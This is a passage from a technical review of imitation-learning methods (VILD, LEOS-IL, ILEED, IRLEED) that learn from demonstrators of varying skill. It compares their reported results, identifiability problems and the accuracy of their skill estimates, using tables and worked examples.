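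4. Raise the reward of the inferred intentions in the demonstrators' states, and lower the reward of what the policy did.
5. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the new reward.

In the fourth step, VILD can pick recordings from skilled demonstrators more often. It chooses demonstrator i with probability proportional to the sum of 1/c_i over the action's dimensions. It partly corrects the resulting bias by multiplying each contribution by a weight, capped at one, equal to the demonstrator's probability under equal sampling divided by the new probability.

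The experiments used ten demonstrators. The three steadiest had noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the other seven ranged from 0.25 to 1. If the estimated variances matched the true ones, the learner would pick the steadiest demonstrator 95% of the time. After the correction, that demonstrator would supply 66% of the total weight on the demonstrations, the next two 25% and 6%, and the other seven about 2% together. Without the cap of one, all ten would count equally again.

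### VILD's results from 2019

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested VILD on four simulated locomotion tasks. They trained an optimal policy by reinforcement learning and added noise to its actions. The noise was Gaussian, as VILD assumes, in half of the settings. In the other half, it grew with time and the size of the action, as in human movement.

The competing methods also used the simulator for training. They were GAIL, ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and three methods related to GAIL: AIRL, which recovers a reward; VAIL, which restricts the information its second network can use; and InfoGAIL, which learns several distinct behaviours. The table gives average returns over five trials alongside the demonstrators' returns.

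| Task and noise | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | Best competing method | VILD, equal sampling | VILD, favouring skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Gaussian | 1,546 | 4,311 | 1,244 | 1,848 | 4,559 |
| HalfCheetah, time-dependent | 1,151 | 4,362 | 2,664 | 1,159 | 4,394 |
| Ant, Gaussian | 1,033 | 3,985 | 1,417 | 1,426 | 3,719 |
| Ant, time-dependent | 1,018 | 3,758 | 1,357 | 1,072 | 3,396 |
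| Walker2d, Gaussian | 1,904 | 4,651 | 1,795 | 2,132 | 3,470 |
| Walker2d, time-dependent | 1,261 | 4,695 | 1,041 | 1,244 | 3,115 |
| Humanoid, Gaussian | 2,946 | 5,220 | 4,274 | 4,840 | 3,781 |
| Humanoid, time-dependent | 1,872 | 5,195 | 4,212 | 3,610 | 4,600 |

VILD with favoured sampling beats every competing method in seven of the eight settings, usually by a wide margin. It also beats the best demonstrator in HalfCheetah. The exception is Humanoid with Gaussian noise, where equal sampling works better. Tangkaratt and colleagues suggest that the bias in the favoured sampling may have hurt performance there.

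Outside Humanoid, most of VILD's gain comes from using the estimated variances to decide whose recordings to learn from. When it infers intentions and estimates variances but samples equally from all demonstrators, it scores within 6% of the average demonstrator in the three settings with time-dependent noise, and 12% to 38% above the average in the three with Gaussian noise.

This may be because VILD corrects the recorded actions but not the recorded states. A noisy demonstrator reaches states that a steady one never does, and the fourth step raises the reward in those states too. If the policy acted with the same noise during training, it would reach them just as often and the effect would cancel, but it acts with almost no noise.

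The conference version of *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the biased sampling may also compensate for a wrong noise model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is also large with Gaussian noise, where the noise model is right. It would have been useful to compare against an ordinary method trained only on the three demonstrators with the lowest estimated variances. If that had worked equally well, the hidden intentions would have been useful only for ranking demonstrators.

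The supervised learning experiments give some evidence for the noise model itself. BC-D, which fits the policy and the noise without a reward, did better overall than plain cloning and about as well as Co-Teaching, a method for handling wrong labels in which two networks train each other on the examples they fit best. In Ant and Walker2d, cloning did well early in training and then deteriorated sharply. Tangkaratt and colleagues attribute this to the network first learning the experts' regular behaviour and later memorising the amateurs' errors. All three supervised methods did worse overall than VILD with favoured sampling.

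VILD can also run without the demonstrators' identities. In the conference version, Tangkaratt and colleagues propose treating each trajectory as if it came from a different demonstrator, although each variance then depends on a single trajectory. In the 2019 paper, they also derive a version in which noise varies by state, but leave it for future work. The policy in that version avoids states where the demonstrators are unreliable on average.

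### A quality label for every pair

LEOS-IL assumes there are only two sources of behaviour, a good policy and a bad one. Every recorded state–action pair comes from one of them, and a demonstrator's skill α_i is the share that comes from the good policy:

P_i(s, a) = α_i P_good(s, a) + (1 − α_i) P_bad(s, a).

Unlike the uniform noise in ILEED, the bad policy can be any behaviour, including a consistent habit. The mixture covers states as well as actions, so if only the bad policy ever drives into a ditch, any action in the ditch counts as bad, even a sensible attempt to get out.

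This formula is a simplification, because a person who blunders and then recovers passes through states that neither policy would reach alone. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it describes a collection of samples, not what happens when someone acts in the world. Their test data fit the formula by construction, because they mixed pairs from an early and a final version of one policy.

### From identity to quality

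The learner doesn't know which pairs are good, but it does know who produced each one. LEOS-IL trains a network to guess the demonstrator from the state and action, and a fixed formula connects this guess to quality. Let x be the probability that a pair is good in a population where half of all pairs are good. The probability that demonstrator i produced the pair is then proportional to

n_i [α_i x + (1 − α_i)(1 − x)],

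where n_i is the number of pairs from that person. The network outputs x, the formula turns x into a probability for each demonstrator, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded identities.

Suppose two people with skills of 0.9 and 0.1 contribute equally many pairs. If the first person produces 74% of the pairs of a certain kind, the formula gives x = 0.8, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If both produce that kind equally often, x is 0.5. If the two people had the same skill, every pair would be equally likely to come from either of them, and knowing who produced a pair would not help estimate its quality.

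The skills are unknown too, so LEOS-IL starts from random values and uses the alternation described earlier. After every few passes of network training, it resets each α_i to the share of that demonstrator's pairs with x above 0.5.

Some runs fail because all the estimated skills converge to nearly the same value. LEOS-IL therefore starts again whenever the variance of the estimates is below 0.0005. It needed only one run in the test with skills from 0.1 to 0.9, but an average of 3 to 10, depending on the task, when skills ranged from 0.05 to 0.15.

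The rule can also reject correct estimates. The true variance of the six skills in the low-skill test is about 0.0012. If the skills had ranged evenly from 0.05 to 0.10, the variance would have been 0.0003, and the learner would have discarded even perfect estimates.

### How many questions to ask the expert

At this stage, the network may have swapped the good and bad labels. To check, LEOS-IL shows an expert a few pairs with their predicted labels. If most are wrong, it swaps every label and replaces every α_i with 1 − α_i.

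Pan and colleagues used five queries in their main experiments. In Ant, using a single query gave a similar return in the low-skill test (5,810 against 5,932) and a somewhat lower one in the general test (5,434 against 6,085). They explain that one query is enough because the labels are more than 99% accurate, but the labels are that accurate only in the general test. In the low-skill Walker2d test, about 14% of the labels were wrong. One randomly chosen query would cause a mistaken swap about 14% of the time there, while a majority of five would do so about 2% of the time, so the four extra queries seem well worth using.

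### Training a policy on the score

LEOS-IL next trains a policy by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − x) as the reward. The network was trained only on recorded behaviour, so its scores may be wrong in the states the new policy visits. LEOS-IL therefore keeps training the network to predict demonstrators' identities, and also trains it to give low scores to the policy's own actions and intermediate scores to blends of those actions and recorded good ones.

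For the last of these tasks, LEOS-IL treats the highest-scoring fraction k of the recorded pairs as good and reselects them as the scores change. Once the selection has nearly stopped changing, LEOS-IL freezes it. Otherwise, a successful policy would reduce its own reward, because the network would still be learning to score the policy's actions as bad even as they came to resemble the good recordings. In the general Ant test, removing the freeze cut the return from 6,085 to 2,130. In the low-skill test, the return fell from 5,932 to 1,018 without the freeze and to 3,316 without reselection.

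A policy can also exploit the score by repeating a few high-scoring actions instead of doing the whole task. Pan and colleagues prove that maximising the reward recovers the good policy, but their proof assumes a condition under which no policy the learner could choose can concentrate on a few actions in this way.

### LEOS-IL's policy results

Besides cloning and ILEED, the comparison included three methods that practise in the simulator. GAIL treats all the recordings as good. RIL assumes that most recordings are good and learns to separate the good from the bad. WGAIL estimates a weight for each recording from GAIL's second network. Pan and colleagues also ran GAIL on the truly good pairs alone, which requires labels that the other methods don't have. They did not include VILD. The table gives average returns over five random seeds.

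| Test and task | Policy behind the good pairs | Best baseline | GAIL, good pairs only | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, Ant | 6,766 | 1,744 (WGAIL) | 5,660 | 6,085 |
| General, HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 4,336 (WGAIL) | 9,278 | 8,751 |
| General, Swimmer | 340 | 116 (WGAIL) | 294 | 305 |
| General, Walker2d | 5,639 | 1,187 (RIL) | 3,703 | 3,959 |
| Low skill, Ant | 6,766 | 1,473 (cloning) | 5,542 | 5,932 |
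| Low skill, HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 3,976 (WGAIL) | 9,194 | 7,335 |
| Low skill, Swimmer | 340 | 49 (WGAIL) | 244 | 195 |
| Low skill, Walker2d | 5,639 | 1,140 (RIL) | 3,533 | 2,962 |

In all eight comparisons, LEOS-IL has the highest return among the methods that don't use true labels. It does about as well as GAIL with true labels in the general test and somewhat worse in three of the four low-skill tasks. The low-skill results are impressive, since only 10% of those data came from the good policy. In Ant, the return stayed between 5,634 and 6,147 when the number of demonstrators varied from two to eight.

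In the general HalfCheetah test, the network labelled almost every pair correctly, yet LEOS-IL reached only 55% of the good policy's return. The remaining shortfall must come from the reinforcement learning stage. In Swimmer, the best checkpoints of cloning and ILEED beat LEOS-IL's final average in both tests, but finding those checkpoints requires the true reward.

In this comparison, Pan and colleagues also gave LEOS-IL the true average share of good pairs as k (0.5 in the general test and 0.1 in the low-skill test), which a real user wouldn't know. In the low-skill Ant test, k = 0.05 gave a return of 5,888, nearly as high as with k = 0.1, but k = 0.15 lowered the return to 3,663 and k = 0.2 to 1,757. The first stage labelled about 20% of the pairs in this test as good, so a user who took k from that estimate would have lost most of the advantage over the baselines. Choosing k well below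 the estimate is safer, since a low k does little harm.

### When counting gives the wrong share

Setting α to the share of a demonstrator's pairs that score above 0.5 is correct only if the score separates good pairs from bad ones. If a fraction h of the good pairs and a fraction e of the bad pairs score above 0.5, that share is hα + e(1 − α), which equals α for every demonstrator only when h = 1 and e = 0.

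Suppose 40% of the good policy's pairs are clearly good, such as braking for a hazard, and 60% are ordinary, such as driving straight along an empty road. Suppose also that 60% of the bad policy's pairs are clearly bad and 40% are the same ordinary ones. In a balanced population, an ordinary pair is good with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6, so it counts as good.

| True skill | Clearly good | Ordinary | Clearly bad | Skill found by counting |
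|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36% | 58% | 6% | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 42% | 54% | 0.46 |

The ranking is right, but the weak driver now seems nearly half as skilled as the strong one. More data would not help, because the scores behind these counts are already exact. Repeating the procedure doesn't help either, because with skills of 0.94 and 0.46 the conversion formula gives the ordinary pairs a score of 0.69. They count as good again, and the estimates stay the same.

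Pan and colleagues assume that some pairs are certainly good and others certainly bad. That assumption holds in this example, but it isn't enough to make the count correct.

Averaging probabilities would solve the problem here if each probability took the person's own skill into account. Of the weak driver's pairs, 42% are ordinary, and 6% are both ordinary and good. An ordinary pair from this driver is therefore good with probability 1/7, and the average is 0.04 + 0.42/7 = 0.10, the true skill. ILEED's skill estimate is an average of this kind.

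The threshold also tends to overestimate skill when every demonstrator is unskilled. A score of 0.5 means that a pair is equally likely to be good or bad only if half of all pairs are good. In a collection where only 10% of the pairs are good, a pair with that score has a 10% chance of being good, so LEOS-IL counts as good many pairs that are probably bad.

The experiments show errors in this direction. In the low-skill Ant test, the first stage labelled nearly all of the 3,000 good pairs as good, but also about 2,900 of the 27,000 bad pairs, which raised the skill estimates by about 0.1. Overlap between the two policies can't be the main cause of these errors, because the general test used the same policies and only about 27 of its 30,000 labels were wrong.

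Pan and colleagues attribute the errors to the similarity of the demonstrators' skills. With skills from 0.05 to 0.15, the formula gives every demonstrator a probability between 16% and 18% of having produced a given bad pair, so knowing who produced a pair barely helps to determine whether the pair is bad. The assumed balance of the population also matters more in this test than in the general test. When they changed it from 0.5 to 0.4, the network labelled every pair as bad, and at 0.6 its accuracy fell to 20%. In the general test, any value from 0.3 to 0.8 gave an accuracy above 99.9%.

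### One good policy and one bad policy

LEOS-IL also needs all the demonstrators to share the same two policies. The score measures how strongly a pair points towards the more skilled people, so a personal habit can get an extreme score whether or not it is good. Suppose two demonstrators have skills of 0.9 and 0.1. The formula can give the first person a probability of at most 90%, at x = 1. If only that person cuts corners, the true probability is 100%, and the network gets closest to it by giving corner-cutting a perfect score. Similarly, a sensible technique that only the weaker person uses gets a score of zero.

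The published experiments can't reveal this problem because the same weak policy supplied every bad pair. A suitable test would give each demonstrator a different weak policy.

VILD doesn't require people to make the same mistakes, but like ILEED's continuous version, it has no parameter for a constant overshoot. Suppose an operator always turns the joint four degrees too far. Subtracting four degrees would correct every recording. But if VILD infers the right intentions, it assigns this operator a variance of 16, the same as someone whose errors scatter randomly with a standard deviation of four degrees.

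## How accurate the recovered skill estimates are

A skill estimate can be far from the truth even when the learner finds the best possible fit, because different sets of skills sometimes explain the same recordings equally well. The models differ in what can be determined from the recordings.

### Scales and ratios

In a Boltzmann model with one shared reward, the demonstrations determine only the ratios between the demonstrators' skill parameters β, because rescaling the reward can cancel any factor common to all of them.

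In IRLEED, the recordings don't determine the ratios between demonstrators' β values, because each person's behaviour depends only on the product β_i(θ + ε_i), where θ is the shared reward weights and ε_i is the person's bias. Suppose the shared reward gives a feature a weight of 4, and one person has a bias of 2 and β = 0.5. The product is 0.5 × (4 + 2) = 3. A bias of −1 with β = 1 also gives 3, and so does a bias of −3 with β = 3. The learner can therefore raise this person's β sixfold while leaving everyone else's unchanged, so even the ranking by β is arbitrary without a further constraint.

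The penalty on large biases selects one of these explanations, but it may not be the true one. Suppose there are two features, the shared weights are (2, 0), and one person has β = 1 and a bias of (0, 1). Multiplying β by the sum of the shared weights and the bias gives (2, 1), and the squared length of the bias is 1. With β = 1.25, a bias of (−0.4, 0.8) gives the same product, but its squared length is only 0.8. The penalty therefore favors a β that is 25% too high, even when the shared weights are known exactly.

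Beliaev and Pedarsani knew the true β of every demonstrator in their grid world, but they mainly compare rewards and returns, not coefficients. They examined the recovered reward only in the grid world, because rewards are hard to interpret in complex environments. They don't guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does.

In ILEED, raising everyone's estimated skill and making the shared policy noisier can leave the fit to the recordings unchanged. Suppose three people have skills of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The recordings fit equally well if the skills are 1, 0.67 and 0.33 and the shared policy is changed to act at random 70% of the time. In general, for a suitable number c, replacing the policy π(a|s) with cπ(a|s) + (1 − c)/|A| and every skill ρ_i with ρ_i/c changes no action probability.

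No skill can exceed 1, so c can't be lower than the highest true skill. If the best demonstrator has a skill of 0.99, this kind of error can raise the estimates by only about 1%. If no demonstrator is skilled, the estimates may be several times too high. A value of c above 1 makes the policy sharper and the skills lower, but c can't exceed 1 if the true policy gives some action zero probability, because sharpening would make that probability negative. Continuous actions have no such limit, since halving every spread in the shared policy and every ρ_i leaves the demonstrators' behaviour unchanged.

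The ranking stays the same under these changes only if the demonstrators visit the same states. If Ana drives only in the north of a city and Ben only in the south, the learner can make the northern policy noisier and leave the southern one unchanged. This raises Ana's estimate but not Ben's, and may reverse their order. In their proofs, Beliaev and colleagues assume that every demonstrator visits every state with some probability. Pan and colleagues argue that in practice, demonstrators who explore separate regions can severely bias ILEED's estimates.

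### When ILEED's solution is unique

When skill varies by state, the embeddings can rule out the false explanations. The proof by Beliaev and colleagues that only the true policy then maximises the likelihood assumes that the learner knows the true embedding f and that two conditions hold for every state s₀. The embedding of s₀ must be a weighted sum of the embeddings of other states,

f(s₀) = λ₁f(s₁) + … + λ_r f(s_r),

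and no constants C₀, …, C_r with C₀ ≠ 1 may satisfy

σ⁻¹(ρ_i(s₀)/C₀) = Σ_k λ_k σ⁻¹(ρ_i(s_k)/C_k)

for all demonstrators at once. Here σ⁻¹(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

In the proof, a false policy can match the likelihood of the true one only if it gives every demonstrator the right action probabilities in every state. The false policy must then be a noisier or sharper version of the true one, with every demonstrator's skill in state s_k multiplied by the same factor, 1/C_k. But the embeddings link skills in different states, so these factors can't vary freely.

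For example, suppose f(s₀) = f(s₁) + f(s₂). The odds of a person's skill in s₀ are then the product of the odds in the other two states. The table shows what happens when the learner tries to raise everyone's skill in s₁ and s₂ by 20%.

| | Skill in s₁ | Skill in s₂ | Implied skill in s₀ | Change in s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, true | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 | |
| Person A, raised by 20% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.93 | × 1.20 |
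| Person B, true | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.22 | |
| Person B, raised by 20% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.34 | × 1.54 |

The false explanation would work for person A alone, with a policy in s₀ that is noisier by the matching amount. But person B's skill in s₀ would have to rise by 54%, and no single policy in s₀ fits both changes. A different pair of factors for s₁ and s₂ might still fit both people, but each additional demonstrator adds an equation without adding a constant, so the condition becomes easier to meet as the number of demonstrators grows.

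The lemma doesn't help when skill is constant. Every state then has the same embedding, and the equation holds for any equal constants C₀ = C₁ = … = C_r. ILEED's constant-skill version therefore always leaves the factor c undetermined.

### What fixes the scale

Each system needs some outside information or assumption to give its estimates a definite scale.

| Model | What the recordings leave open | What can settle it |
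|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule with a shared reward | One factor common to every β | Setting one person's β to 1, or fixing the size of the reward |
| IRLEED | Each person's β separately | The penalty on biases, together with starting values and training time |
| ILEED, constant skill | One factor common to every ρ | A demonstrator known to be perfect |
| ILEED, skill varying by state | One factor for each state | Correct embeddings that link the states |
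| LEOS-IL | Which label means good, and both ends of the skill scale | An expert's answers, and pairs that only one of the two policies produces |

LEOS-IL can mistake a mixture of good and bad behaviour for a pure policy. Suppose two demonstrators have skills of 0.9 and 0.1. The learner could define the good policy as the first demonstrator's behaviour and the bad policy as the second's, giving them skills of 1 and 0. This explanation fits the recordings perfectly, but Pan and colleagues exclude it by assuming that some pairs are certainly good and others certainly bad. No such pairs exist under the false explanation, because both demonstrators sometimes produce every pair.

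Carreno-Medrano and colleagues fix the scale in their discrete method by requiring the reward weights to sum to one. Without this constraint, doubling both the weights and the temperature would leave the behaviour unchanged. Most of their candidate sets of weights have to be rescaled to meet it. Their search method only caps the sum of the weights, so it relies more on its prior for the temperature.

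### LEOS-IL's estimates in simulation

In simulations, researchers can compare the estimates with known skills, but they usually generate the data from the same error model that they then fit. Such tests show how accurate the estimates are when the model's assumptions hold.

Pan and colleagues report the most complete results. On Ant, a simulated body that learns to move, each demonstrator provided 5,000 state–action pairs. With two demonstrators whose true skills were 0.1 and 0.9, the estimates averaged 0.101 and 0.899 over five seeds. The table shows average errors for different numbers of demonstrators, with skills spread evenly over each range.

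| Demonstrators | Error, skills from 0.1 to 0.9 | Error, skills from 0.05 to 0.15 | Lowest and highest estimate, skills from 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.140 | 0.193 and 0.287 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.058 | 0.106 and 0.208 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 0.097 | 0.148 and 0.246 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.023 | 0.073 and 0.175 |

When the skills vary widely, the estimates are almost exact. With six demonstrators, the average error stayed below 0.004 in all five locomotion tasks. The error was larger in the low-skill test, ranging from 0.028 in Swimmer to 0.134 in Walker2d.

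The low-skill errors are nearly the same for everyone, so the estimates preserve the ranking and the differences between people. With two demonstrators, for example, the estimated gap is 0.094 and the true gap is 0.1. The estimates don't preserve ratios, however. In Walker2d, the best of the six demonstrators was three times as skilled as the worst, but the ratio of their estimates, 0.287 and 0.179, is only 1.6. The estimates would also mislead anyone deciding whether the data contain enough good behaviour to be useful, since the average estimate is 0.23 when only 10% of the pairs are good.

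Pan and colleagues write that the low-skill errors grow as the number of demonstrators falls, but six demonstrators gave a larger error than four. Chance differences between runs may explain this. When Pan and colleagues varied the number of questions to the expert, the first stage labelled 96% to 97% of the low-skill Ant pairs correctly with one, three, seven or nine questions, but only 90% with five. The number of questions can't have caused the difference, because the questions come after the first stage's training and can only swap all the labels. With 96% to 97% accuracy, the skill estimates would have been only about 0.03 too high, instead of the published 0.097.

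The published standard deviations don't show this variation. For the six low-skill Ant demonstrators, Pan and colleagues give an error of 0.0965 ± 0.0024, supposedly across seeds. But 0.0024 is almost exactly the standard deviation of the six demonstrators' average errors. The number of bad pairs labelled as good had a standard deviation of 735 out of 30,000 between seeds, which would shift the average skill estimate by about 0.025, far more than 0.0024.

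These errors do little harm to the policy, so a high return is weak evidence that a system has measured skill accurately. Pan and colleagues ran a version of LEOS-IL that was given the true skills, and it did only slightly better than the normal version in two of the low-skill tasks. One reason is that the second stage relabels the recordings. On Ant, this raised the share of truly good pairs among those labelled good from 52% to 98%. Recounting each person's good pairs after relabelling would probably have given much better skill estimates too, though partly because Pan and colleagues supplied the true average share of good pairs.

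### ILEED's rankings

Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED's ranking of simulated demonstrators in Obstacles, the grid world with a penalty for collisions. Two populations had the same average skill but different spreads.

| True skills | Ranking loss | Reward of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

If the loss is the share of pairs placed in the wrong order and each population had ten demonstrators, a loss of 0.27 means about 12 of the 45 pairs were wrong. Random ordering would get about half the pairs wrong.

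The drop in accuracy is surprisingly large. With ten evenly spaced demonstrators, the skill gap between neighbours would shrink only from 0.10 to 0.08, which should mostly affect close pairs. More likely, some training runs converged to a bad policy and then ranked demonstrators by how closely they followed it. The lower reward fits this explanation, but results from two populations in one small world aren't enough to establish it.

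Beliaev and colleagues conclude that ILEED accurately estimates demonstrators' true expertise. Their evidence concerns how demonstrators rank by skill, not the values of ρ, and it doesn't cover cases where skill varies by state.

### Recovering reward and skill together

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues estimated each simulated person's skill and reward from that person's recordings alone. They used six temperatures in three groups. To illustrate each temperature, the table also lists how often a person would choose the better of two actions whose values differ by 1.

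| Group | Temperature (1/β) | β | Better action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| High skill | 0.01 | 100 | Over 99.99% |
| High skill | 0.09 | 11 | Over 99.99% |
| Medium skill | 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| Medium skill | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Low skill | 5 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Low skill | 10 | 0.1 | 52% |

The main experiment had 300 runs, five for each combination of five random maps, four sizes of hypothesis set and three skill groups. Each simulated person gave 20 trajectories to the same goal from random starting points, and the learner's hypotheses always included the true weights and temperature.

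The method recovered high and medium skill well. It also identified demonstrators with low skill, but couldn't distinguish a temperature of 5 from one of 10. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues suspected that the method needed more data, so they ran 100 more low-skill tests with up to 40 trajectories, and the estimates improved. In the two-action example, the difference between temperatures of 5 and 10 would reach two standard errors after about 1,600 choices, compared with about 30 for temperatures of 0.5 and 1.

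How accurate the estimates for experts appear depends on the error measure. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used the absolute difference in temperature, so mistaking 0.01 for 0.09 is an error of only 0.08, while mistaking 5 for 10 is an error of 5. In β, the inverse of temperature, the first error is 89 and the second is 0.1. The two expert temperatures, 0.01 and 0.09, produce almost identical behaviour whenever one action is clearly better, so small temperature errors don't prove that the method can distinguish them.

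In one comparison, the learner assumed the same fixed, incorrect weights for every person. Its skill estimates were less accurate than those from joint estimation, particularly for people with high and medium skill. This is presumably because someone who skilfully pursues a goal the learner doesn't expect appears to make many mistakes. In the longer low-skill tests, the learner's estimates did not improve with more trajectories. A model that gives every demonstrator the same reward risks similar errors when their goals differ, and more data won't remove that risk.

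Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also tested the opposite mistake, in which the learner infers the reward while assuming the wrong skill. They measured regret, the average difference between the soft values of the states under the true and estimated weights, divided by the largest true value. Regret was about a hundred times larger than when the learner estimated reward and skill together.

For low-skilled people, joint estimation recovered the weights less accurately, yet its regret stayed near zero. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues suggest that different weights can lead to the same behaviour. The way regret is measured probably also keeps it low, because the measure uses the person's true temperature. At a temperature of 5, four equally likely actions add an entropy bonus of 5 × log 4 ≈ 6.9 at every step. The reward for a step is at most about 1 when the weights sum to one, so wrong weights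 barely change the total.

The method placed most people in the right skill group after five trajectories, but needed about 15 to estimate their reward weights. In these tests, the learner's short list of hypotheses included the correct one. When Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tested people who matched none of the hypotheses, the average skill error tripled and regret rose about sixfold. The skill error grew with the distance between the true temperature and the nearest one on the list. Raising the number of weight vectors from 20 to 100 helped the method find better weights for these people but had no significant effect on the skill error.

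The search method, which isn't restricted to a short list of temperatures, did better than the discrete method. In 100 tests with true temperatures between 0.01 and 5 and with 40 trajectories each, the discrete method's average skill error was about 1.5 times as large and its regret about 2.5 times as large, although the two methods recovered the direction of the weights almost equally well (average cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.90). The list had no temperature between 1 and 5, where about 80% of the true values lay, so a list with more temperatures might have removed much of the difference.

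### Chess players of different strength

The true ρ and β of real people are unknown, so testing the estimates on people requires an outside measure of skill. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also applied their approach to real user data, but the clearest published comparison with an outside rating comes from chess. Beliaev and colleagues used endgames with only kings and pawns, taken from games played on the site Lichess in 2019. They divided the players into five equal groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator. The learner was given the group that made each move, but not the ratings or the rules of chess.

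| Rating group | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated skill | 0.9207 | 0.9274 | 0.9298 | 0.9328 | 0.9329 |

The estimates rank the groups in the correct order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But the estimates for the two strongest groups differ by only 0.0001, and the paper gives no measure of uncertainty, so it isn't clear whether the method can tell them apart. Taken literally, the estimates mean that the weakest group plays 7.9% of its moves at random and the strongest 6.7%. Beliaev and colleagues point out that a few percentage points of accuracy can correspond to a large difference in rating, and they base their conclusion on the order of the estimates rather than their values.

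The test also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is estimating each player's skill separately. Beliaev and colleagues sorted the players by rating before training and pooled the moves within each fifth. An application without ratings would have to estimate each player's skill from far fewer moves, and individual habits would no longer average out. The result shows that ILEED can detect a difference between large groups, but not that it can rate a person.

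It's also unclear how far the estimates measure strength rather than predictability. ILEED's learned policy played poorly, losing an average of 3.27 pawns per move as judged by the chess program Stockfish, compared with 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random moves. Beliaev and colleagues counted a position with an unavoidable checkmate as −100 pawns, so a few blunders dominate these averages. They roughly estimate that ILEED blundered into such a position about 3% of the time, cloning 4% and random play 12%. A player's ρ measures agreement with this weak policy, so a good but unusual move may lower a strong player's estimate. Strong players may have ranked higher partly because their choices resemble one another more.

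Chess would allow a stricter test. A program such as Stockfish can evaluate every legal move, and using these evaluations as the action values in a Boltzmann model would fix the scale of β. The learner could then estimate a coefficient for each player and compare it with the player's rating, using moves not used in the fit. Beliaev and colleagues used Stockfish only to grade the learned policies.

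### When people's mistakes have a pattern

An estimate can be precise and still misleading if the error model is wrong. Suppose 20 drivers repeatedly pass the same ten junctions, each with a better and a worse road. Nineteen drivers always take the better road. The twentieth does so at nine junctions but always takes the worse road at the tenth. ILEED with constant skill gives this driver ρ = 0.8, because 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 90%. A driver who errs at random 10% of the time at every junction gets the same estimate. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the twentieth driver only needs to be told about one turn. It also implies that this driver will take the better road at the tenth junction 90% of the time, when the true rate is zero.

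In a Boltzmann model, the skill estimate depends heavily on how much value the demonstrator loses through the habit. The table assumes that the learner knows the true values and that the two roads differ in value by 1 at the other nine junctions.

| Cost of missing the turn | Estimated β | Predicted share of correct choices at the other nine junctions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 98% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 90% |
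| 5 | 0.26 | 56% |

In every row, the driver always chooses correctly at the other nine junctions. Under the Boltzmann rule, a skilled person is very unlikely to make a mistake that loses a lot of reward, so one such habit makes the driver appear to choose almost at random. IRLEED would then give this driver's recordings little weight at every junction, unless a reward bias accounted for the habit.

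If nineteen drivers miss the turn and only one makes it, ILEED reverses the ranking. It learns the wrong road as part of the shared policy and gives the nineteen a skill of 1 and the best driver 0.8. This mistake can't be detected from the recordings, because they would look exactly the same if the nineteen were right.

Pan and colleagues make a similar criticism of uniform noise, noting that someone may consistently struggle with one skill without acting randomly overall. They also ran ILEED on data with systematic mistakes, which could have shown how far its skill estimates go wrong, but they reported only its returns.

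### Demonstrators who act to teach

People may also behave differently because they know a robot is learning from them. In Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' scenario, people steer the robot to show it their preferences, but the error model assumes they are only trying to take the route they prefer. A teacher might take an unnecessarily wide detour around a forbidden area to make the rule obvious. Under the model, this can only be a mistake or a sign of an unusually strong dislike of the area.

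Suppose two roads differ in value by 1, and a teacher deliberately takes the worse one on 40% of trips to show the robot what it looks like. The teacher's estimated skill is β = log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. A driver who isn't teaching and takes the better road 88% of the time gets β = 1.99, so the teacher seems about a fifth as skilled. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues define skill by comparing a person's choices with that person's own objective, so by their definition the teacher may be a perfect expert. But none of the five features in their reward describes how informative a route is, so the learner can't represent the teacher's objective.

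Teaching can also raise an estimate. A demonstrator who records only clean trips on easy roads will seem more consistent than one who shows the robot how to handle a skid. A robot operator might drop a nut on purpose to show how to pick it up. ILEED would tend to lower this operator's skill estimate and give the recovery less weight, although it may be the only recording of what to do after dropping the nut.

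## When each person gives only a few demonstrations

Even when the recordings could in principle determine everyone's skill, an estimate from a small sample can be far from the truth. How far depends on the error model, how much choice people had in the recorded states, and whether the learner estimates each person's skill separately.

### How many actions an estimate needs

Suppose the learner already knows the shared policy and only has to estimate one person's skill. This is the easiest case, and a learner that must also find the policy will usually do worse. Each state has four possible actions, one of which is right, and the person's mixture weight in ILEED's model is ρ = 0.8. The person therefore takes the right action 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 85% of the time.

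After n independent actions, the observed share of right actions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/n). Accuracy equals 0.25 + 0.75ρ, so the learner estimates ρ by subtracting 0.25 from the share and dividing by 0.75. The division also increases the standard error, to about 0.476/√n for ρ. That is 0.21 after five actions, 0.07 after 50 and 0.02 after 500.

Comparing two people takes more data, because both estimates have errors. For skills of 0.8 and 0.7, the difference reaches two standard errors at about 215 actions each. With 50 actions each, the weaker person takes the right action more often than the stronger one in about 14% of cases.

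Very small samples also push estimates to the ends of the scale. With five actions, a person with ρ = 0.8 gets all five right 44% of the time, and the best estimate is then 1. A person with ρ = 0.2 gets at most one right 34% of the time. That score is below chance, so the best estimate is 0. With these estimates, ILEED would attribute everything the first person did to the shared policy and ignore everything the second person did.

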